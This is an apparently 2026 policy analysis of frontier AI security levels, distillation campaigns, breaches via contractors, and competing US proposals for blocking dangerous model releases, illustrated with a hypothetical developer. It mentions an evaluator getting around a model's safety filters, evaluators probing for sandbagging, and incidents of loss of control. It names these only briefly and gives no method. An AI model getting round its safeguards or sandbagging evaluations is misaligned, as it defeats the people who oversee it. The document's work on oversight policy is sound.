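The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. A few believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore warned that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An inspector could check whether a company had installed a particular device, but could not easily prove the company would keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

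### How far developers have got

Developers were far below the upper levels in 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) stated that no company then met SL3. It gave no company-by-company evidence, and outsiders could hardly have collected any.

Anthropic introduced what it calls ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and said they were not meant to stop either the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 promised to maintain or improve on those protections. It also recommended security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models could significantly help expert teams make novel biological weapons or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic did not commit to meeting SL4 itself.

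In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Since then, the nonprofit SL5 Task Force has tried to work out what it would take. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security chiefs and staff from the developers took part, and the acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though this doesn't commit either company to the contents.

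The developer would keep its best models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would sit in sealed "enclaves", each in a single building, where computers could run only code that the company had already tested and signed. Staff who needed to move a lot of data between enclaves would have to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these measures might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, as many companies now do.

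Much of this takes years to prepare. Developers would need specially shielded buildings, and chips that protect the weights even from the computer the chips are plugged into. Current chips don't fully do this, and developers can influence future designs only if they talk to the manufacturer early enough. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It is mainly thinking of a company close to fully automating AI research, which OpenAI expects to happen by 2028. Even if both schedules hold, models that can automate AI research could be built before SL5 is in place.

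Protecting training methods may be even more disruptive, because they exist in people's heads as well as on servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's security levels to cover them. The first two levels are mostly basic good practice. At the third, staff would notice the restrictions, such as a ban on using their own devices for research. At the fourth, the company would restrict their foreign travel and make them report certain relationships, and at the fifth they might have to live on site. A company that did this would probably lose some of its best researchers to competitors that did not, which is a good argument for a legal requirement that applies to every company.

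Companies probably also need the government's help to reach the most demanding security levels. A company can't check a job applicant against classified intelligence, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level. Federal agencies have so far offered guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many of the government's technical standards, has drafted recommendations for AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST is also preparing lists of voluntary security controls for AI systems.

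### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation requires only access to the model, not a break-in, and the copier often buys that access under a false name. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

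These numbers are large for a customer but small for training a model. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. The copiers were collecting examples of the hardest skills to develop, such as programming and using software tools, rather than teaching a model language from scratch. A small amount of good data can help a lot with those skills.

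The US government made a broader accusation in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies name six companies, say the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They say Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

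Some of the advisory's details are wrong or questionable. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model was available until August 2025 or later. The list of models that Moonshot distilled includes one whose weights OpenAI had given away. Anthropic's evidence still supports the general accusation against three of the six companies, but it is weaker support for the claim that distillation is the core of their strategy, since Moonshot and the others also do a lot of their own research.

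A security program of the kind RAND describes would do little to stop this copying, because the copiers use the same service as everyone else. Anthropic found that resellers running networks of false accounts replaced any account the company banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed its questions with those of ordinary customers. Martindale (2026) adds in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a copier can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to detect than questioning the model directly.

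Developers often hide a model's full reasoning partly to make distillation harder, but this protection can fail too. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made copying cheaper.

Shared alerts are one of the more useful parts of Anthropic's proposal, because a developer that sees 200 suspicious accounts may not realize that the same people have another 300 at a competitor. The three federal agencies also recommend sharing intelligence across companies. OpenAI doesn't mention distillation in its blueprint, but it asks for legal certainty that developers may share information about threats. That would help if developers worry that competition law forbids such sharing.

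A law that keeps a dangerous model off the market would also keep outsiders from distilling it, because they can't query a model they have no access to, but it would not stop anyone from stealing the weights.

### Contractors, vendors and evaluators

Several known failures began with an outside party that had been given access. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model before mid-2024, and arguably two. A Meta model leaked in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers, and a model from the French developer Mistral leaked in early 2024 after the company shared it with early customers.

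In April 2026 a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group located the model with the help of information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. It had reportedly used the model since its limited release, though not for cyberattacks. According to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said the breach was confined to a vendor's systems and did not affect its own.

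The group used the model but apparently did not copy its weights. Anthropic's June list of reportable incidents covers stolen or maliciously altered weights but not unauthorized use, so a developer might not have had to report a case like this to the agency. Leaving out unauthorized use looks like a mistake, because someone using a model without permission can do much of the harm a thief could, at least until the company notices.

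Evaluators can also be a weak point. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the summer's incidents at the three companies involved the same vendor. Nobody stole a model in those cases. But if a few specialist firms test every leading model, an attacker who broke into one of them could reach several developers' models at once.

For most tests, good security and good access are compatible. An evaluator testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack needs to query it with its filters off, but doesn't need a copy of the weights. Evaluators can work on the developer's own machines, as METR does at Anthropic, so a small nonprofit doesn't have to pay to defend itself against foreign intelligence agencies. But the developer could watch the evaluators' work, so the law would have to forbid it from using security logs to learn about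 their findings in advance.

The conflict gets worse at the higher security levels. Under the SL5 draft, researchers who study a model's internal workings would have to work inside an enclave, using code that the developer had tested and signed. An evaluator looking for signs of sandbagging would therefore need the developer's approval for each new tool. If only 30 people could access the weights, a team of six evaluators would fill a fifth of the places.

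Protecting training methods can make independent evaluation harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing a company into compartments so that no employee knows all of its important methods. At the highest security level they propose, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. But a risk report covers all of a developer's models together, and METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic to find out how fast the company's research was progressing. An evaluator restricted to one compartment couldn't have answered that question. A reasonable exception would let a few carefully vetted evaluators see information from different compartments, provided that neither the developer nor the administration could reject an evaluator for having written a critical report.

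Defenses against distillation may also interfere with testing by independent researchers. These researchers often send a model thousands of similar questions on one narrow subject, a pattern Anthropic looks for to detect copiers. The federal agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. If a developer mistook a researcher for a copier, the researcher might publish results about a deliberately worsened model. Researchers could register to avoid this, but the developer would then know who was testing its model.

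### What the public could know

Publishing a full account of a company's defenses would help attackers, so some secrecy is unavoidable. Anthropic's proposal would give the public a general description, which could be little more than an assurance that the company takes security seriously.

Other dangerous industries have faced the same difficulty. A separate RAND study looked at security rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where oversight bodies had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The American nuclear regulator publishes a general description of the attackers a power plant must be able to repel, but keeps the details secret. It stages mock attacks on each plant at least every three years and sends Congress a yearly report, part of which is public.

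A law on frontier AI could copy much of this. Each developer would state which of RAND's security levels it was aiming for, who had tested its defenses and when, and whether the testers had reached the weights. Little of this information would help an attacker. Anthropic has said publicly that its ASL-3 protections were not built to stop a determined state, and any state planning to steal from it had probably already assumed that.

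A failed test is harder to handle, because announcing it before the company has fixed the problem could invite a real attack. The agency could receive the full result immediately and publish a summary after a fixed period, such as 90 days, even if the repairs weren't finished. A company that needed longer would have to ask the agency for an extension, and the agency could require it to remove the weights from any networked system in the meantime.

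## How could a government stop a deployment under the developers' proposals?

Protecting a model's weights from theft doesn't help if the developer itself releases a dangerous model. Suppose a fictional developer, Hazel, plans to release a new model on May 1. An evaluator builds copies of the control systems of 20 water and electricity companies and tells the model to break in. The model gets into 13 of them and could have cut off the supply in six. Hazel's filters block such requests at first, but the evaluator finds a way around them within two days. The evaluator concludes that the model would seriously help anyone who wanted to attack infrastructure.

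Hazel disagrees, arguing that staff at real utilities would notice an intruder and that it would quickly ban any customer who misused the model. Nobody knows of a particular group planning an attack. What happens next depends on which proposal has become law.

### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the evaluator would be CAISI. Hazel would have to submit its model before public release if the model was among the most capable and CAISI had built up enough expertise for the requirement to apply. CAISI would test the model's abilities and safeguards, and assess the risk of the system customers would get. It would then recommend changes, which might include stronger filters or an initial release only to security companies.

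Hazel could reject all of them. OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, which would have to disclose what the evaluation found and how it responded. Hazel could put the model on sale on May 1, as long as it disclosed that CAISI considered the model a danger to utilities and that Hazel thought the tests were unrealistic.

The pressure on Hazel would come mostly from this disclosure. Hazel would publish the findings itself, so it could describe them in the mildest accurate terms. OpenAI leaves much of the process undefined, including whether Hazel must publish before the release and whether CAISI would retest the model if Hazel changed its filters. OpenAI also wants CAISI to use classified data and computers. Officials might well classify a method for shutting down a water company, and then Hazel couldn't tell the public much about the most alarming result.

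Khan's review of the blueprint calls the arrangement "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) She thinks disclosure with liability is workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit after an attack doesn't undo the damage.

Hazel would still have some reasons to heed a federal warning. OpenAI wants developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" and to face consequences if they fail to meet safety obligations. A regulator might therefore be able to penalize Hazel after the release, though OpenAI names neither the regulator nor the penalty. If Hazel had ignored a written warning, it would also struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

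The blueprint's ban on federal use of unevaluated frontier systems would add little, because Hazel's model would have been evaluated, even though the result was bad.

Officials might also stop Hazel with other powers, such as export controls. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used these in June to force Anthropic's best models offline. OpenAI's plan would give the department a detailed account of why Hazel's model was dangerous, but no power designed to deal with such a model.

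### What happens if CAISI runs out of time

OpenAI wants Congress to set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline is 45 days and CAISI has two teams, each of which needs 30 days to evaluate a model. If one model arrives each month, CAISI can keep up. If five developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two evaluations on day 30, two on day 60 and the last on day 90. Three of the five developers could therefore release their models after day 45, before CAISI had finished evaluating them.

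Khan's main criticism is that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Busy periods are quite likely, because developers often release competing models within days of one another. A developer that expected a bad result could also choose a busy week. The words "other constraints" might even cover a delay the developer caused by answering CAISI's questions slowly.

Khan suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of letting the release go ahead automatically. In this example, 45 extra days would be enough to finish all five evaluations. The last developer would lose up to 45 days of sales, a substantial but limited cost. Congress could also pause the deadline while CAISI waits for access that the developer owes it.

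OpenAI says it wants to avoid "a single institutional gatekeeper" because good evaluation needs several sources of expertise. Under the blueprint, developers could share their models with private evaluators and researchers before or during CAISI's review. OpenAI also doesn't want the process to discourage iterative deployment, in which a company releases a series of versions and learns from how people use them. It wants CAISI to take on new responsibilities gradually because building a new institution is hard.

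Khan accepts that it is legitimate to want to keep a single government censor from blocking a company's release, but she thinks that removing the only binding way to stop a release reduces safety.

Most of OpenAI's reasons support having several evaluators and a short deadline more strongly than they support denying everyone a veto. Even if five evaluators tested Hazel's model and all agreed that it was dangerous, Hazel could still release it. OpenAI's point about new institutions is more persuasive, since an inexperienced agency with a veto could make serious mistakes. But that is a reason to delay the veto until the agency has more experience, as OpenAI would do with the evaluation requirement.

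### The options in Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's framework wouldn't require the regulator to test Hazel's model. The agency would review Hazel's system cards and risk reports, along with the independent evaluator's findings, and could act if it identified any of four violations:

- Hazel had not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
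- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- Hazel's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four listed categories, even with safeguards in place.

The last of these comes closest to Hazel's case. Anthropic includes cyberattacks on its list and refers to the developer's assessment "and/or" the independent evaluation, so the evaluator's finding should be enough even if Hazel's own report rated the risk as low. But the evaluator would have to go beyond "serious help" and conclude that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. An evaluator might hesitate to write that if it knew the finding could take a client's main product off the market.

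After identifying a violation, the agency could seek a fine for deploying a model with inadequately controlled risks. It could also seek to ban Hazel from deploying further covered models until Hazel corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models Hazel had already deployed.

None of these clearly stops the first release of the model that caused the concern. The finding of catastrophic risk must concern models "as deployed", the ban covers "further" models, and the limits on use cover models that are already released. Anthropic's proposal also doesn't require the independent review to happen before a release. If Hazel's staff were already using the model, the agency could argue that Hazel had deployed it internally. Otherwise, the agency might have to wait until May 1 and then try to restrict the model. This gap is probably unintended, since Anthropic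 wants a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but Congress would have to fix the wording.

Anthropic also lists three safeguards against abuse of these powers. First, the agency could obtain remedies only by suing. If a catastrophe was imminent, the court could hear the case faster, or the agency could impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless the court upheld it. Second, the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Third, the agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards and give developers a fast way to challenge its decisions in court.

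Anthropic says policymakers can mix and match these options. The combination they choose could matter more to Hazel than the evaluator's finding.

| Combination | What happens to Hazel's model |
|---|---|
| Fines only, through a lawsuit | It goes on sale on May 1, and Hazel may have to pay a fine months later |
| Limits on use through a lawsuit, with provisional remedies | The agency can restrict it immediately if a catastrophe is imminent; otherwise it stays on sale until the court rules |
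| Limits on use imposed directly by the agency, with fast court review | The agency takes it off the market, and Hazel has to go to court to bring it back |

Suppose Hazel expects to earn $3 billion from the model in its first year, and a court takes 60 days to rule. Sales over those 60 days would be about $490 million. If the law allowed only fines, a fine of $100 million would probably not stop the release. If the agency could restrict the model directly, Hazel might lose the $490 million even if the court later decided that the model was safe enough. Who has to go to court therefore determines whether a mistake during those 60 days hurts Hazel or the public.

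The rule that the agency could not act on its own view of the risk would matter most if the independent evaluator had missed the danger. Suppose officials knew from classified reports that utilities were poorly defended and that a hostile group was looking for a model like Hazel's. If the evaluator had done a competent job and found no significant risk, the agency could do nothing under these powers. This would protect Hazel from an official with a grudge, but it would also give Hazel a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

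This safeguard could also conflict with Anthropic's hope that a government agency will eventually do the independent evaluator's job. If the regulator did that job, its own view of the risk would count as the "independent evaluation" that allowed it to act. To preserve the safeguard, Congress would have to give the two roles to separate bodies.

Equal treatment would help Hazel if the agency had ignored a competitor's model with the same hacking abilities, because the agency would have to explain the difference or restrict both models. Anthropic had its own reasons to want such a rule. According to Khan, it published the framework on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department restricted its models. It was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)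 recounts that the department excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contractual restrictions on Claude's use.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny, an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. But the framework included a range of options, while the draft contains a narrow power that would be difficult to use.

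The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop Hazel. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, DC would decide. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of the three dangers listed in the draft bill, which include cyberattacks.

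According to the bill text Hashim quotes, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

The procedure would begin with an evaluator registered with Commerce. Hazel could pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If the evaluator found an "imminent enumerated risk", it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The evaluator might decide that the danger from Hazel's model was serious but not imminent, since nobody knew of a planned attack. The 72-hour rule would then not apply, and Commerce might not learn about the danger in time.

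If the evaluator did report the risk, Commerce would still have to make its own detailed case. Suppose experts on both sides agreed there was a 3% chance that someone would use the model to cause a $2 billion blackout in its first month on sale. Commerce would argue that this was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage. Hazel would reply that the expected loss was only $60 million, and that an event with a 3% chance of happening was not imminent.

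The reported threshold specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, so the judge would have to decide what probability is high enough. Waiting wouldn't necessarily make that decision easier. If the chance of harm were 3% each month, the chance over a year would be about 31%, but a danger spread over a year is harder to describe as imminent.

The draft also changes the role of the independent evaluator. In June, Anthropic suggested that the agency should be able to act on an evaluator's finding of "significant risk", and perhaps only on such a finding. Under the draft, Commerce would have to form its own judgment and prove it, and the court would not have to give the evaluator's finding special weight. A developer that refused to give its evaluator proper access could face a ban under the June framework. The draft would allow a block only if a catastrophe were imminent, which the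 refusal would make harder to prove.

### What critics objected to

The draft drew criticism from people who had regarded Anthropic as an ally. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that a company long seen as the safety-promoting developer had "found itself on the defensive". Hashim wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

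Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry", because it would have the court consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. The omission may not matter much, since Commerce would have to prove an imminent catastrophe to get an order at all, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore that danger afterwards. But courts deciding on ordinary injunctions weigh the harm to both sides. If the statute mentioned only one side, Hazel's lawyers could argue that Congress wanted that side to count for more.

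The draft also drew criticism because it would let evaluators certify themselves, without a license or minimum standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hazel could avoid its problem by hiring an evaluator that wouldn't build copies of 20 utilities' control systems. The ban on payments that depend on the results wouldn't prevent this, because Hazel could agree on a fixed fee and hire a different evaluator the next year if it disliked the findings.

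Commerce could not correct this later, because the draft would give it no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could adopt stronger rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, argued that a law displacing many state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Anthropic's 2025 warning about rigid standards also supports letting an agency update them, since a law without that power would be at least as rigid.

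Accounts differ on which other officials could still act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim says it would bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the bill wouldn't replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers.

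If Cimino is right, the draft would also protect developers less than it appears to. Commerce could spend months trying to prove its case against Hazel before a judge who owed it no deference, or it could issue an export control order, as it did against Anthropic in June, and face very little court review. Officials in a hurry would probably choose the order. The draft's procedure would then rarely apply in an emergency, and developers would remain exposed to the arbitrary treatment that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

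Hashim thinks the draft is cautious because of how the administration treated Anthropic, and that the company is now focused on protecting itself. The concern is reasonable, since a president who disliked Hazel could use a broad blocking power to ruin it, whatever its model could do. But an independent court, published evidence and equal treatment would guard against that without requiring the government to wait until a catastrophe was imminent.

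### Anthropic's replies and revisions

Cimino replied to the criticism within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, and said that it didn't include everything the company wanted. Cimino added that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, were too new for Anthropic to have put into legal language.

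Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which he called "not precise enough". The new version would make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. On the other criticisms, he said only that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm and that Anthropic would keep discussing the burden of proof.

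Cimino defended the thresholds by saying that they came directly from California law. California uses the same numbers to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and write about, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may stop a model. If a law requires a company to study only very large dangers, other laws can still address the rest. But limiting the power to block in the same way could force Commerce to leave a model on the market when it expected 40 people to die.

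Cimino defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking a model because the power to do so is substantial. But he accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power when it was warranted. He wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent chemical or workplace risks.

Mowshowitz thinks the workplace comparison supports the critics. Under federal workplace safety law, the Labor Department can ask a court to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Danger to a single worker can be enough, so the department doesn't have to show that 50 people might die. Mowshowitz argues that the government needs to be able to act at least this quickly on frontier AI because some of the possible harms are irreversible. He wants it to be able to take a model down before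 the dispute is settled.

He also points out that the government already did this with Fable 5, in what he calls a terrible, ad hoc way that damaged relations with American allies. He would prefer a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court. He takes seriously the risk that officials would abuse this power, especially by using it as a threat.

A short temporary order looks like the best way to reconcile these concerns, and Anthropic had already suggested something similar in June. If a judge took Hazel's model off the market for ten days while both sides prepared their evidence, Hazel would lose about $82 million in sales. That is a large loss if the alarm is false, but much smaller than the damage from the blackout. The order would expire unless Commerce persuaded the judge to extend it, so officials couldn't keep the model off the market just by delaying.

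Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the broader power Amodei proposed on November 30 would cover training and internal deployments as well as releases, if they "present an unacceptable risk to the public". The government could therefore act against Hazel well before May 1, which would close the gap in the June framework. Private testers would need a license, so they could no longer certify themselves.

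Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions. In American law, that usually means that an agency decides and gives its reasons, and a court may then review the decision. On questions of fact, the court generally accepts the agency's conclusion if the evidence reasonably supports it, even if the judge would have reached a different one. If Amodei means this kind of process, Commerce would have a much easier task than under the October draft, in which the court would decide everything "without deference".

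Amodei calls the principles "an early outline", and they leave out details that would decide Hazel's case. He doesn't define "unacceptable", say who would have to prove it, or specify whether Hazel could sell the model in the meantime. If the government allowed the release and an attack followed, Amodei's liability principle, which Mowshowitz quotes, would still let the victims sue Hazel if it had failed to take reasonable care.

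| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned release of one of the most capable models | Any of four violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
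| Decision-maker | The developer | A court or the agency, depending on the options chosen | A federal court | The government, through an administrative process |
| Burden of proof | None; the developer only has to disclose the findings and its response | The agency must establish a violation | Commerce must prove its own case, and the court owes it no deference | Not specified |
| Default | The developer waits for CAISI until the deadline, then may release | The developer may release, unless the agency can act before a court rules | The developer may release until a court stops it | Not specified |
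| Remedy | Recommendations and public disclosure | Fines, bans on further deployments, limits on deployed models | A court order blocking release or use | A block on release, internal deployment or training |
| Hazel's model | Goes on sale with a published disagreement | Depends on the options chosen | Goes on sale unless a judge finds the threat imminent | The government could stop it before May 1 |

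## How do the bills before Congress differ from what developers asked for?

Since July, the leading bills in Congress would give the government more power over releases than OpenAI asked for in June and, in most respects, more than Anthropic did. They have also moved away from both companies' June positions on state law. The first big House draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years, but none of the three main bills in December would override a stronger state law.

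### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of this bill on June 4, two days after OpenAI published its blueprint. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. LawAI reports that Trahan joined because of news about what Mythos could do in cyberattacks.

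The draft was 269 pages long and included sections on jobs, fraud and data centers. Its rules for frontier developers were close to California's. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety framework, including how it protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The government would therefore have judged Hazel, the hypothetical developer with the dangerous hacking model, largely by Hazel's own safety framework.

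Two provisions in the draft matched OpenAI's requests fairly well. One would have established CAISI by statute, and the other would have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share cyber threat information without breaking competition law.

Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then wrote a shorter bill that covers only frontier AI.

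### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9925. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and divides their developers into tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
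| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | A safety framework; an annual compliance audit; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator, with a report at least every six months |

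Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented companies that each trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would all be exempt. If each trained a model with ten times as much computation, all three would count as large, including Cedar, which Anthropic's test leaves out. None would count as very large, so none would need a licensed evaluator.

The bill counts later rounds of training towards the total, while Anthropic's framework is unclear about whether they count. However, the Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

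For the largest companies, the bill combines the compliance audit that OpenAI wants with the independent evaluation that Anthropic wants. It could therefore catch both an altered score and a poor test like the one the fictional developer Dogwood used.

Developers would still choose and pay their evaluators, but Commerce would license them. Commerce would have to revoke the license of any evaluator whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. Commerce could also order another assessment to check an evaluator's findings, similar to the repeat measurements in the Gujarat experiment. The threat of losing a license is probably weaker, because a bad approval may not lead to a visible failure for years.

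The bill also settles several questions that the companies' proposals leave open:

- A developer that redacts a report would have to give Commerce the full version. If officials thought a redaction in an evaluator's report was too broad, Commerce would have 30 days to rule on it.
- Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify.
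- The ban on false statements in reports about models covers only what a developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The bill's security rules cover less than Anthropic's proposal, which also includes training systems, secret methods and regular penetration tests. Under the bill, a large developer's framework would have to explain how the company protects unpublished weights from tampering or theft. The company would have to follow that plan, and an auditor would check that it did, but the bill doesn't specify what kind of attacker the plan must stop.

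### How FRONTIER would handle Hazel's model

If Hazel were large enough to need a licensed evaluator, the evaluator would ask whether it had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be easy to pass. A 3% monthly chance of a $2 billion blackout is an expected loss of $60 million a month, or $720 million a year, and Hazel expects the model to earn $3 billion that year. Revenue is only a rough guide to a model's value to society, but Hazel could make a reasonable case that the benefits outweigh the risk.

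ARI objected to this part of the bill because developers would do the calculation first and decide for themselves whether to release. An evaluator could disagree and recommend changes, and Hazel would have two weeks to answer, but the recommendation would not by itself stop the release on May 1.

The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, internal use or release, but would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's October draft also requires an imminent risk, but FRONTIER defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. The Secretary could argue that the risk would begin when the model went on sale, even though nobody knew of a planned attack. Hazel could reply that 3% was not material.

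The order would take effect as soon as Hazel received it. Hazel could then ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to a federal court. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to win in court first. The Secretary could also act without an evaluator's finding, and so could respond to a danger the evaluator had missed.

Penalties for defying an emergency order would be much heavier than those for other violations. Hazel would earn about $8 million a day from the model, so it would still keep most of that after a fine of $1 million a day, the ordinary maximum. For violating an emergency order, the maximum would be $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

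The same summary says that no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers some protection against a repeat of June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, although officials might avoid this limit by citing a different reason.

The first evaluations might not start until about 18 months after the law passed, even if Commerce licensed an evaluator as soon as it finished the licensing rules. Commerce would have about six months to write those rules, and very large developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first available evaluator. The duty to be evaluated would never begin if no evaluator qualified.

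### The Senate draft and the coalition letter

In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The bill would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. It would override state AI laws.

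If Hazel released its model and an attack followed, a duty of care would mean judging whether Hazel had taken proper precautions, not just whether it had published and followed its own framework. Before a release, the power to block it would matter more, but the negotiators had not settled how strong to make that power.

The senators in the talks also disagreed about who should run the tests. Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz described the talks as covering catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, a shorter list than either company's. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week, but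 no text was public as of September 14.

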